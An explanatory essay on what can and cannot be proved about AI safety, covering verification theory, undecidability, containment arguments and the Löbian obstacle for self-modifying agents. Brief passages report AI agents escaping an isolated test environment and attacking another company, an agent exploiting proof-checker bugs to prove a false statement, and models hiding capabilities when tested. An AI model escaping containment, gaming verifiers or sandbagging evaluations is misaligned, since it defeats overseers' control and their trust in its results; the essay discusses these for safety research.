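# Limits of provable safety claims for advanced AI: what cannot be solved in principle and what can be guaranteed

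## What does it mean to say that an AI system is provably safe?

An AI system is provably safe if someone has proved mathematically that it will follow a stated rule, provided that certain assumptions hold. The idea comes from computer science, where researchers have been proving things about programs since the 1960s. In AI, it is one branch of work on alignment, which means making an AI system behave as the people who build or use it intend. Many definitions of alignment also include the system's goals and values, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that scientists barely understand what goals today's models have, if any, so most research in practice deals only with behaviour.

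Developers mostly try to make AI systems safe by training and testing them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests cannot give enough confidence in very capable systems, and that developers should have to supply quantitative guarantees, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do.

The word "proof" is easy to misread. The best-known example of proved software is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices). In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, counted over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words like "unhackable" or "bug free". The proofs' guarantees are conditional, and the project's own list of frequently asked questions explained why they don't make seL4 unhackable or bug free.

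### The four parts of a guarantee

From here on, a guarantee means a proved statement of the form "if these assumptions hold, this system has this property". It has four parts: the system, the specification (the precise statement of the property), the assumptions, and how strongly the conclusion follows from them.

Suppose a tank of gas feeds a pipe through a valve, and the pipe may burst if the valve is open while the tank pressure is above 8 bar. A small program controls the valve. Once a second, it reads a pressure sensor. If a worker has asked for gas and the reading is 8 bar or lower, the program sends the signal "open"; otherwise it sends "close". The system is this program, and the specification is that the valve is never open while the tank pressure is above 8 bar.

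The proof uses the statement "if the last signal was 'open', the last reading was 8 bar or lower". This is true at the start, because the program begins by sending "close". Each pass through the loop keeps it true, because the program sends "open" only after checking that the reading is 8 bar or lower. It is therefore true after any number of passes. Computer scientists call such a statement an invariant. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, describe invariants as the usual way for a finite argument to cover infinitely many runs.

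So far the proof covers only signals and readings. To cover the valve and the tank, it must also assume that the reading equals the true pressure and that the valve moves when, and only when, the program signals. Suppose the sensor sticks at 6 bar while the pressure in the tank climbs to 11. The program opens the valve and the pipe bursts. The theorem is still correct, but its assumption about the reading was false. Murray and van Oorschot make the general point that a proof is a deduction about a formal model, whereas the security of a real machine is an empirical matter, so no accident can refute a sound deduction. They cite row-hammer attacks on computer memory. Proofs about software commonly assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to that cell, but row-hammer changes it without such a write.

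A different failure occurs if the sensor works but the engineer wrote 8 bar for a pipe that can bear only 6. At 7 bar the valve opens, as the theorem permits, and the pipe bursts. Every assumption held, but the specification was wrong. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives an example closer to AI. A travel agent's AI books hotels for a family and must prove before each booking that the hotel's recorded rating is at least 7 out of 10. The rating comes from an AI model that both parties chose in advance. The proof establishes that the recorded rating is high enough, but whether the family will like the hotel depends on how well the model judges hotels.

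Or someone may run a hose around the valve. Gas at 11 bar then reaches the pipe while the valve stays shut, so the specification is still true of the real plant but no longer protects the pipe. Kang and Kim describe a similar breach, in which AI agents escaped by a path that the barrier did not cover. In July 2026 OpenAI ran the agents on hacking tasks inside an isolated environment. They fetched software from a package registry that had a restricted connection to the internet. The agents escaped through that connection, and roughly 700 went on to attack the company Hugging Face.

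The valve proof also assumes that the tank's pressure does not rise past 8 bar between sensor readings, which the program takes once a second. This assumption is easy to miss. Murray and van Oorschot compare such conditions to the fine print of an insurance policy, and warn that some are buried so deep in a formal model that even experts overlook them. The remedy in verified software is to publish a list of the assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works correctly and has not been tampered with, and that devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory.

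A list of conditions like that is also the best argument for having a proof, because a sceptic can examine a few named conditions instead of thousands of lines of code. An engineer can then weaken some of these conditions by accepting a trade-off. If the sensor may be wrong by 0.2 bar, for example, lowering the program's threshold to 7.8 bar restores the guarantee, but the program will then refuse gas in some cases where adding it would have been safe. For AI systems that act in the open world, the list has to include a world model, which is a formal description of the system's surroundings and is much harder to get right than a description of a tank.

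The fourth part is strength. The valve theorem holds without exception, given its assumptions, but other guarantees hold only with some probability. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for models that may be wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved relative to it should hold in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the valve's sensor takes one reading a second and misreads with probability at most one in a million. The rule then gives a lower bound of about 92% on the probability of a day without a violation, about 35% for twelve days, and practically zero for a year. The valve may well do far better than that, since most misreadings are harmless, but a bound so close to zero is vacuous because it is compatible with almost any actual probability of a violation.

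The weakest kind of guarantee holds only in the limit. A program might estimate how far off a sensor is by comparing the sensor's readings with those of a second gauge, and a theorem might show that the estimate approaches the true error as the number of comparisons, or the computing time, grows indefinitely. Unless the theorem also gives a rate of convergence, it doesn't bound how wrong the estimate could be at any particular time. Dalrymple and colleagues accept such results as guarantees but rank them below bounds that hold after a finite time.

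Machines in complicated surroundings can rarely be proved completely safe. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) reports that nobody has proved that a self-driving car will never crash in real traffic, partly because the proof requires so much computation and the methods are so conservative.

### Safety, liveness and the system that does nothing

The valve's specification is a prohibition, which makes it a safety property in the sense of Lamport (1977). *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* divided the properties that one proves about programs into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Lamport's example was a buffer with room for b messages, which one process fills while another empties it. He used an invariant to prove the safety property that the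 number of messages stays between 0 and b. An example of a liveness property is that a program eventually finishes.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ, and a property P as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every run outside P goes wrong at an identifiable point, after which nothing can put it right:

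for every σ not in P, there is a point i such that, for every continuation β, the first i states of σ followed by β are not in P.

If the valve is open at 9 bar at three minutes past two, no later good conduct undoes it. P is a liveness property if no finite beginning is ever beyond rescue:

for every finite beginning α, there is a continuation β such that α followed by β is in P.

"Every request for gas is eventually met" is a liveness property, because however long the worker has waited, the valve may still open later. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so a full description of what people want from a machine will normally include both.

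The safety component alone can be very easy to prove. In *Liveness* (2024), Lamport takes the rule that two processes must never use a shared resource at the same time, and points out that an algorithm in which no process ever uses it satisfies the rule trivially. Similarly, a valve program that only ever sends "close" meets the 8-bar specification without a sensor. Inaction can still violate a safety property that sets a deadline, as Lamport also observes. "The valve opens within ten seconds of a request" is a safety property by the definition above, because once eleven seconds pass without the valve opening, nothing later can undo the violation. The program that only sends "close" violates this property. Hillel Wayne's statement in the newsletter Computer Things that a system which just sits there satisfies all safety properties is therefore slightly too strong. However, most of the prohibitions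 that people want for AI systems contain no deadline, and inaction satisfies them.

A negative guarantee is a guarantee that a specified bad outcome will not happen. It does not ensure that the system is useful or that other bad outcomes will not happen. For example, a valve that stays shut above 8 bar protects the pipe, but if the tank has no other outlet, pressure can build until the tank bursts.

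Writers on AI often use "safe" more loosely than this. Dalrymple and colleagues say in a footnote that they mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whatever their logical form. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, Soares (2022) sets a low bar for calling an artificial general intelligence safe: the risk that deploying it kills over a billion people must be at most 50%. He also complains that readers take "AI safety" to mean that a safe but useless machine would count as success. A system with a proven negative guarantee may be useless in this way, so a reader also needs to know what the system provably or demonstrably does.

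### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a procedure that decides whether a system meets its specification. It is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and complete if it never rejects a system that meets it. Neither property is enough on its own, because a verifier can be sound by rejecting every system or complete by approving every system.

A verifier for valve programs might approve a program only if a test for "reading at most 8" comes directly before every "open" signal. This verifier is sound but incomplete, because it rejects a safe program that runs the test a few lines earlier and stores the result. Engineers usually accept this trade-off, since they would rather rewrite a safe program than approve an unsafe one that may destroy the pipe. They also cannot always avoid it, because Rice's theorem and related results imply that, for most questions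 about what programs do, no verifier that always answers can be both sound and complete for every program.

Soundness also lets people use work from an untrusted source. An AI may write both the program and the proof, by any method, and a sound checker will accept only correct proofs. The checker's soundness then becomes one of the assumptions. Kang and Kim report that in 2026 the makers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, had to fix several soundness bugs, including one that an OpenAI agent had exploited in two different ways to prove a false statement.

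### Four claims that sound alike

People who call a system safe may mean that nobody has seen it fail, that it passed its tests, that it will not fail in use, or that it cannot fail.

The valve program's record of no observed failures covers only its past use. If the tank never went above 8 bar in five years of service, a program that ignored the sensor would have the same record.

Passing a test suite is better evidence, since the engineers will have tried 8.1 bar and other awkward cases. Each passed test settles its own case, but as Kang and Kim argue, a list of such cases proves a claim about all cases only if the list is known to be complete, which it almost never is for real systems. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment that its agents escaped. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI also evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards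 within a day. Unlike a valve, an AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested and hide what it can do, so Casper and colleagues call for evaluations that still work when this happens.

The claim that a system will not fail in use is a prediction about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble. This is weak evidence that the car fails less than once in a million miles, because a car that fails at exactly that rate, at random, would still have a clean first million miles about 37% of the time. The evidence also applies only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

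Only a proof can support the claim that a system cannot fail, and only under the proof's assumptions. The seL4 project states that even mathematical proof gives no absolute guarantees about the physical world. If a proof shows that a system in a plant cannot fail as long as its sensor is right, the plant's owner still needs calibration records for the sensor and an inspection of the pipework to conclude that the system will not fail in use. That evidence is empirical and fallible, and it can be weak even when the proof is flawless.

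### Three meanings of "unsolved"

Researchers who call a safety problem unsolved may mean that nobody has solved it yet, that solving it would take too many resources, or that solving it is impossible under stated definitions. Only the third meaning gives researchers a reason to stop looking for a solution.

The seL4 team has not yet proved the system's current start-up code correct, though it had already proved an earlier version. The team considers it clear that all the listed software assumptions could in principle be removed, although joining the separate proofs into one framework remains a serious scientific challenge.

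A safety proof can also be out of reach because it takes too much computation or human work. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle we can determine whether it is safe by checking every state it can reach. If the valve program stores a 16-bit reading, one bit for the worker's request and one for the signal, it has 262,144 states, which a laptop can check almost instantly. With 300 more bits of memory, it has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yet if the extra memory has no effect on the valve, the three-line proof still works. A claim that proving safety is impractical therefore always applies to a particular method and the resources it currently requires. Writing specifications and proofs by hand took so much work that it long held formal methods back, but Ciliberto and colleagues expect this obstacle to disappear as language models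 take over the task.

An impossibility result is a theorem, and it depends on its definitions. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will halt. The theorem concerns a single procedure for all programs, running on machines with unlimited memory. It does not rule out a proof about a particular program, such as the one for the valve program. Anyone who cites such a theorem against a proposed AI design has to show that the design requires what the theorem rules out.

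## Do undecidability theorems rule out proofs that an AI is safe?

No, they rule out a verifier that gives a correct verdict on every possible program, and a developer doesn't need one to prove a single AI system safe. Several published arguments still conclude from these theorems that nobody can contain or verify an advanced AI, but each relies on an extra assumption about what the AI or its verifier must be able to do.

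### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Turing proved that no algorithm gets every case right, and the theorem has a short proof.

Suppose an algorithm D takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program halts on that input. We can then write a program G that takes the code of a program p and uses D to check whether p halts when run on its own code. G loops forever if D reports that p halts, and stops if D reports that p doesn't halt. When G runs on its own code, it does the opposite of what D reports, so D is wrong about G. This contradicts the assumption that D is always correct, so no such D exists.

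Computer scientists call a question like this undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Running a program long enough will confirm that it halts, if it does, but can never confirm that it won't, because it might stop at the next step.

In 1953 Henry Rice showed that the difficulty extends far beyond halting. Rice's theorem is about semantic properties, which depend only on what a program does and not on how its code is written. "Sometimes prints the letter X" is semantic, whereas "is less than a hundred lines long" is not. If some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof shows that such an algorithm would solve the halting problem:

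1. Suppose an algorithm C decides the property for every program.
2. Take a program that loops forever and does nothing else, and assume that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, work with the opposite property, which C also decides once we reverse its answers.)
3. Pick a program q that has the property.
4. For any program M and input w, write a new program N. It first runs M on w with no visible effect, and then does exactly what q does.
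5. If M halts on w, N reaches its second stage and behaves just like q, so N has the property. If M never halts on w, N loops forever and does nothing else, so N lacks the property.
6. C's verdict on N therefore reveals whether M halts on w. Since no algorithm can reveal this for every M and w, C does not exist.

Writing N is mechanical, and nobody needs to know whether M halts in order to write it.

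### From halting to harm

"This program never causes harm" is a semantic property once harm is defined precisely enough. Some programs have it and some don't, so Rice's theorem applies. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same result directly. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds, and assumes its designers have a perfect definition of harm. It also assumes a function Harm(R, D) that correctly determines whether running program R on input D would harm humans. It then constructs a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and afterwards runs a routine that harms people. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem.

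To reach the conclusion in the paper's title, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms people. They define a machine as containable only if some control strategy blocks it when it would do harm and lets it run otherwise.

That definition requires a verifier that is both sound and complete. A more cautious strategy would block every run that it can't show to be harmless. This would prevent all harm, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, but would also block some harmless runs. They conclude that in practice the best we can hope for is a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This is true of a verifier that must always answer "harmful" or "harmless", but a cautious designer can ensure that the verifier errs only by blocking harmless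 runs.

HaltHarm is provably unsafe, since it does harm when given a T that halts at once. That also makes it a strange example of a program whose safety nobody can determine. The undecidability result is that no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether HaltHarm does harm on that input.

It can still be possible to verify a machine that can simulate any program. The proof itself depends on running T harmlessly in isolation. If a simulator can run every program but has no means of performing a forbidden operation, it provably never performs that operation. It may still do harm in a way the specification doesn't cover, for instance if its output persuades somebody to do something terrible.

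### "All programs" and "this program"

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made the basic objection a few weeks after the paper appeared. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) draws a comparison with mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement. Similarly, engineers want to know about the particular program they are about to run, rather than about all possible programs.

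The difference is in the quantifiers. The theorems establish that

there is no algorithm V such that, for every program p, V gives the right verdict on p.

Undecidability theorems do not show that a particular program cannot be proved safe. The concept of undecidability does not apply meaningfully to a single program. Given one algorithm that approves every program and another that rejects every program, one of them must be right about the program in question. The developer still needs a proof to know which.

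Some individual programs are still very hard to prove safe or unsafe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which of them may run. One example program checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a proof of the conjecture would also prove the program safe. The conjecture was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026.

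For any gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that the gatekeeper never approves. The program searches for evidence that would lead the gatekeeper to approve it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the gatekeeper would approve an unsafe program, which it never does. So the evidence doesn't exist, the search never ends, and the program does nothing forbidden. In Pérez-Acle's experiments, such a program was only about 940 characters longer than the gatekeeper it was written against. The construction is closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what an AI can prove about itself and its successors.

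To estimate how often a gatekeeper would meet such cases, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught all of them. Running them for only 8 steps missed 30% of the longest unsafe programs. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction arises in adversarial cases, not typical ones. This is reassuring about ordinary code, but less so about code from a capable AI that is trying to get something past the gatekeeper, because such an AI would not write random programs.

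Designers can also avoid the hard cases by accepting only the kinds of programs they know how to verify. The Linux operating system does this with eBPF, a mechanism for loading small extension programs into the kernel. Its verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe programs too. Pérez-Acle's general condition for this to work is that the gatekeeper has a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list doesn't have to contain every safe program.

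CSER similarly proposes building AI systems that don't execute arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had already accepted that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, but argued that a superintelligence limited in this way could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. CSER replies that the problems people care about are not arbitrary, so an AI could surpass humans at all of them without being able to run arbitrary programs.

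This is the real disagreement between the two sides, and neither proves its case. Today's AI agents routinely write and run code in general-purpose languages, which supports the position of Alfonseca and colleagues. But a designer can let such code compute anything and restrict only what it can do to the outside world. The theorems allow this, and whether such a system would be useful enough is an engineering question.

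### Systems that rewrite themselves and machines of every size

The arguments so far treat the AI as a fixed program, but an advanced AI might modify its own code. Suppose we have proved the current version harmless, and an update would replace it with the program "run M on w, then do harm". The new version is harmless if and only if M never halts on w. An algorithm that correctly judged every proposed update would therefore solve the halting problem.

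Rice's theorem also applies to some fixed update rules. Suppose the property is "gives an answer to every input", and the update rule changes each program so that it answers at most the input 0. No updated program has the property, so the update changes a program's status exactly when the original program had it. No algorithm can decide that for every program. But if we already know that a program answers every input, we know that the update will remove the property. So we may be able to predict what an update will do to a system we have already verified, even when no algorithm can do so for every program.

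A system can keep changing without losing its certificate of safety. The valve program from the previous section could revise its forecast of gas demand every night and send it to the supplier. The proof about the valve would still cover every version, provided that no update could change the lines that check the pressure and control the valve. Alternatively, the system could install an update only if it came with a proof of safety that a checker had accepted. Both rules exclude some harmless improvements.

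A supervisor doesn't have to work out for itself whether each action or update of a general AI is safe if the AI supplies a proof for the supervisor to check. A proof checker can be much simpler than the system that finds the proofs. Without such proofs, the supervisor would have to be a general AI too and would be equally hard to verify, which seems to lead to a regress.

Undecidability can arise even when every system considered is finite. Turing's theorem is about machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but in 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved an undecidability theorem about finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects and the relations between them, and a computer with a fixed amount of memory can be modelled as one. Such structures can be described in first-order logic, the standard formal language built from "for all", "there exists", "and", "not"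 and the like. For any single finite structure, an algorithm can determine whether a sentence in this language is true by going through the objects. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. Searching through larger and larger structures will find a counterexample if there is one, but no general method can confirm that there is none.

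For AI, this means that a developer can in principle check a system on one particular machine, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary specification holds on machines of every finite size. Like Turing's theorem, Trakhtenbrot's rules out only a method that works for all sentences, so some particular claims about every size can still be proved. The valve program's three-line proof, for example, holds however much spare memory the machine has. A developer who knows which hardware the system will run on may not need a claim about every size.

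### Safe, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a result that sounds more damaging: a safe and trusted AI system cannot be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). The three terms have special definitions:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. On every instance of a task, it either answers correctly or abstains, for example by answering "don't know".
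- Trust is the assumption that the system is safe.
- A system is an AGI if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance of a task, the system can also solve that instance with a probability above zero.

One of Panigrahy and Sharan's tasks is to determine whether a program halts on every input. In the simplest case, the system A is deterministic and always finishes. They write a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A outputs that the program halts, the program loops forever. Otherwise, it stops immediately.

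If A answered "halts", the answer would be false. A safe system makes no false claims, so A does not give that answer, and the program therefore stops. This short proof that the program halts assumes nothing about A except that it is safe. Anyone who trusts A accepts that premise and so has a provably correct solution, but A can never output it. By the definition above, A is not an AGI. If A is in fact unsafe, the human's proof has a false premise.

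Giving A the same premise doesn't help, because if A used it to answer "halts", the program would loop. If the developers build an improved system A′ that solves this instance, Panigrahy and Sharan can write a new program that runs A′ instead.

They also prove a variant with a time limit of T steps, in which there is an instance where a safe system must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps, even though the correct answer has a short proof. Another variant relaxes safety to let the system state probabilities, as long as they are within 0.25 of the true ones. For every such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but on which the system always abstains.

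For every safe and trusted system A, there is a program that A can't classify, but the program depends on A, and a different safe system can correctly report that it halts. Failing on this one program is enough to disqualify A as an AGI, even if A surpasses every human at everything else. The comparison also favours the human, because the program runs A but not the human. A human would fail in the same way on a program that ran a perfect simulation of them. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior, and that a safe system may still solve a vast number of interesting instances.

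The theorem shows that a system which never makes a false claim must sometimes answer "don't know". For most purposes this is a minor limitation, and it does not rule out a highly capable system being safe. But "safe" here means only that the system makes no false claims, so a safe system could still help someone build a weapon.

### Building systems that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose, in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, that developers build AI systems that are easier to verify than arbitrary programs. They assume a judge, a computable function that takes an input and the AI's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They call an AI aligned if the judge approves its output on every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether any given AI is aligned. But developers can construct infinitely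 many aligned systems if they start from a finite set of models and operations that they have proved aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment.

Melo and colleagues add the requirement that the system always halts, because the judge can't evaluate an output that never arrives. An ordinary neural network meets this requirement, since it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. If its input has L bits, a verifier can in principle run the judge on all 2^L inputs. It takes less computation to run the judge each time the system is used and replace any rejected output with a default output that the judge approves.

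An agent that calls a language model repeatedly until it considers its task finished may run forever, even if the model always halts when producing a single answer. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the agent a utility function in which the penalty for running eventually exceeds any possible reward. Unlike the counter, the utility function ensures halting only if the agent acts to maximise it.

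Despite the paper's title, guaranteed halting alone does not make alignment decidable. For any machine M and input w, we can write a program that accepts any whole number n, runs M on w for n steps, and returns a bad output if M has halted by then and a good one otherwise. This program halts on every input, but all its outputs are good if and only if M never halts on w, so deciding whether it is aligned would again solve the halting problem. The 2^L check works because the inputs also have a fixed size.

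The largest assumption is that the judge can be defined, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge is the main difficulty in practice. They also acknowledge that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned. The filter needs an acceptable default output for every input, which may not exist for a car that is already skidding. They show that combining layers of a neural network preserves halting, but they don't present a set of useful operations that preserves the judge's approval. Their guarantee for a realistic system therefore comes from the filter and can be no better than the judge.

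### Why finite memory is not enough

A deterministic machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it receives no new input, it must return to an earlier state within 2^m steps. It then repeats the same cycle forever, so if it has done nothing forbidden by then, it never will. We can therefore decide whether it is safe by running it for 2^m steps, and the halting problem is not an obstacle for such a machine.

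However, verification can take far too many steps to be practical. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2^80 steps as a tractable limit, while a machine with one megabit of memory has around 2^1,000,000 states. Even a cleverer verifier can't avoid this problem in every case. Pérez-Acle adapts Turing's argument to a program with a time limit, which runs the verifier on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. If the verifier answers well before the time limit, its prediction is wrong. A verifier that is always right about programs with m bits of memory must therefore take on the order of 2^m steps on some of them, and it needs roughly m bits of memory or more itself.

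This lower bound, too, applies only to a verifier that must give a correct verdict on every program. A verifier that is allowed to answer "don't know" can be fast, and whether it will approve a useful AI system depends on how the developers built the system.

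## Can an AI prove that it, or a successor it builds, is safe?

An AI can prove many particular facts about its own code or a successor's, but it can't prove, within its own proof system, that everything the system proves is true. This limit follows from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It is a problem for an AI that acts only on proofs and must decide whether to build a successor that works the same way, because the successor is safe only if what it proves is true.

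### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Let T be a proof system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Assume that a computer can check proofs in T and that T includes the basic arithmetic of whole numbers. The standard example is Peano arithmetic. We can encode proofs as numbers, so sentences about numbers can also express facts about proofs. The notation is:

- T ⊢ φ means that T proves the sentence φ.
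- □φ is the sentence "T proves φ", written in T's own language.
- ¬φ means "not φ", and φ → ψ means "if φ, then ψ".
- ⊥ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. T is consistent if it doesn't prove ⊥, so ¬□⊥ is the sentence "T is consistent".

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, some true sentences have no proof in T. Gödel constructed a sentence G that is equivalent to "T does not prove G". If T proved G, a computer could check the proof, so T would also prove "T proves G", which contradicts G. A consistent T therefore doesn't prove G, so G is true. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) infers that a fixed verifier for such an AI must be either incomplete or inconsistent, but engineers already accept incomplete verifiers.

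The second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥, the sentence that asserts T's consistency. A proof of ¬□⊥ in T would give little assurance anyway, since an inconsistent T would prove every sentence, including ¬□⊥.

In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general theorem:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The sentence □φ → φ means "if T proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for sentences φ that it already proves. Gödel's second theorem is the case where φ is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

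The proof uses a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ. Like G, L refers to its own provability.

1. Suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ.
2. If T proves L, then T also proves □L → φ, which is equivalent to L. It proves □L too, since a computer can confirm the proof of L. Together these give a proof of φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ □L → □φ.
3. Combining the first two steps gives T ⊢ □L → φ.
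4. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L.
5. A computer can confirm this proof, so T ⊢ □L.
6. Steps 3 and 5 give T ⊢ φ.

### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied this to AI systems that build other AI systems. It calls an agent "tiling" if its decision rule approves building very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats.

Suppose a parent agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. T now also contains the parent's assumptions about the world. The parent is considering building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. S(b) means "action b is safe".

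1. The parent knows the successor's code, so it can prove "if the successor does b, then □S(b)".
2. To approve the successor, it has to prove "if the successor does b, then S(b)", for every b.
3. It could get from one to the other if it could prove □S(b) → S(b).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves safe.

Let b be opening the gas valve at 11 bar, which T proves unsafe. If the parent could prove □S(b) → S(b), it could also prove that T doesn't prove S(b). An inconsistent system proves every statement, including S(b), so the parent would have proved T consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that is possible only if T is inconsistent.

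The parent could still approve the successor if it could predict everything the successor would do and prove each action safe. But this requirement defeats much of the purpose of building a more capable successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) endorses Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's principle that a satisfactory theorem must allow for successors whose actions the parent can't predict.

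The obstacle arises only when the successor's safety depends on the truth of what it proves. The proof about the gas valve, for example, holds regardless of what the successor proves, as long as the successor can't alter or bypass the pressure check. Today's AI agents generally don't prove that an action is safe before they take it, so the obstacle doesn't affect them in this form either.

It also matters whether the parent sees the successor's proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may act once it has verified a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant to look for a proof. If the assistant reports only that it has proved A, this establishes □A (that A is provable) but not A, so the machine can't act. If the assistant sends the whole proof, the machine can check it line by line and so prove A itself.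 A self-modifying system can likewise require a proof with each update, but it can't prove in T that this rule will never admit an unsafe update.

An extremely long proof may be infeasible to check. The designers could let the machine act when it proves □A (that A is provable in its theory T) as well as when it proves A, but Weaver shows that this doesn't cover every case. For example, for each number g, T can prove that T proves "g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". But if T is consistent, it can't prove that no number encodes such a proof, because that would prove T's own consistency.

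Weaver adds a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The enlarged system proves that all its theorems are assertible. It cannot in general infer A from "A is assertible", so designers would have to let the machine act on assertible sentences. It also gives up, for sentences about assertibility, the logical law that either a sentence or its negation holds. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic assertible. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) similarly weakens the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences.

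### Weaker successors and shorter proofs

A parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. From a system T₀, we can form T₁ by adding the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ, then form T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. A parent that uses T₅ can then approve a successor that uses T₄. But each generation drops a level, and an agent that uses T₀ can't approve any further successor in this way. Starting at T₁₀₀ allows a hundred generations of successors, each able to prove less than its parent.

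Another option is to trust only proofs up to a certain length. For any particular sentence φ and number n, a consistent T can prove

if φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then φ.

For any fixed n, T can prove that if φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then φ holds. The method is to check every string of up to n symbols. If one of them is a proof of φ, then T proves φ and the conditional follows. If none is, T can prove that by the same search, and the conditional is true because its first half is false. The search quickly becomes impractical, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100. Shorter arguments exist for some claims of this kind, but no single proof can cover every n unless T already proves φ. Such a proof would establish □φ → φ, because □φ means that φ has a proof of some length, and by Löb's theorem T can prove □φ → φ only if it proves φ.

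### Trust in degrees

An agent can also use probabilities instead of proof. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, announced a result of this kind by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). Their agent assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. It can know its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not exactly, and this imprecision avoids the usual paradoxes of self-reference. Their proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but does not give an algorithm to compute them.

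*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm updates its prices each day while a slower process produces theorems. It sets them so that no trading strategy a reasonably fast program can compute will earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If such a program can find a pattern in which sentences are true, the prices must therefore reflect it eventually, often long before the proofs arrive.

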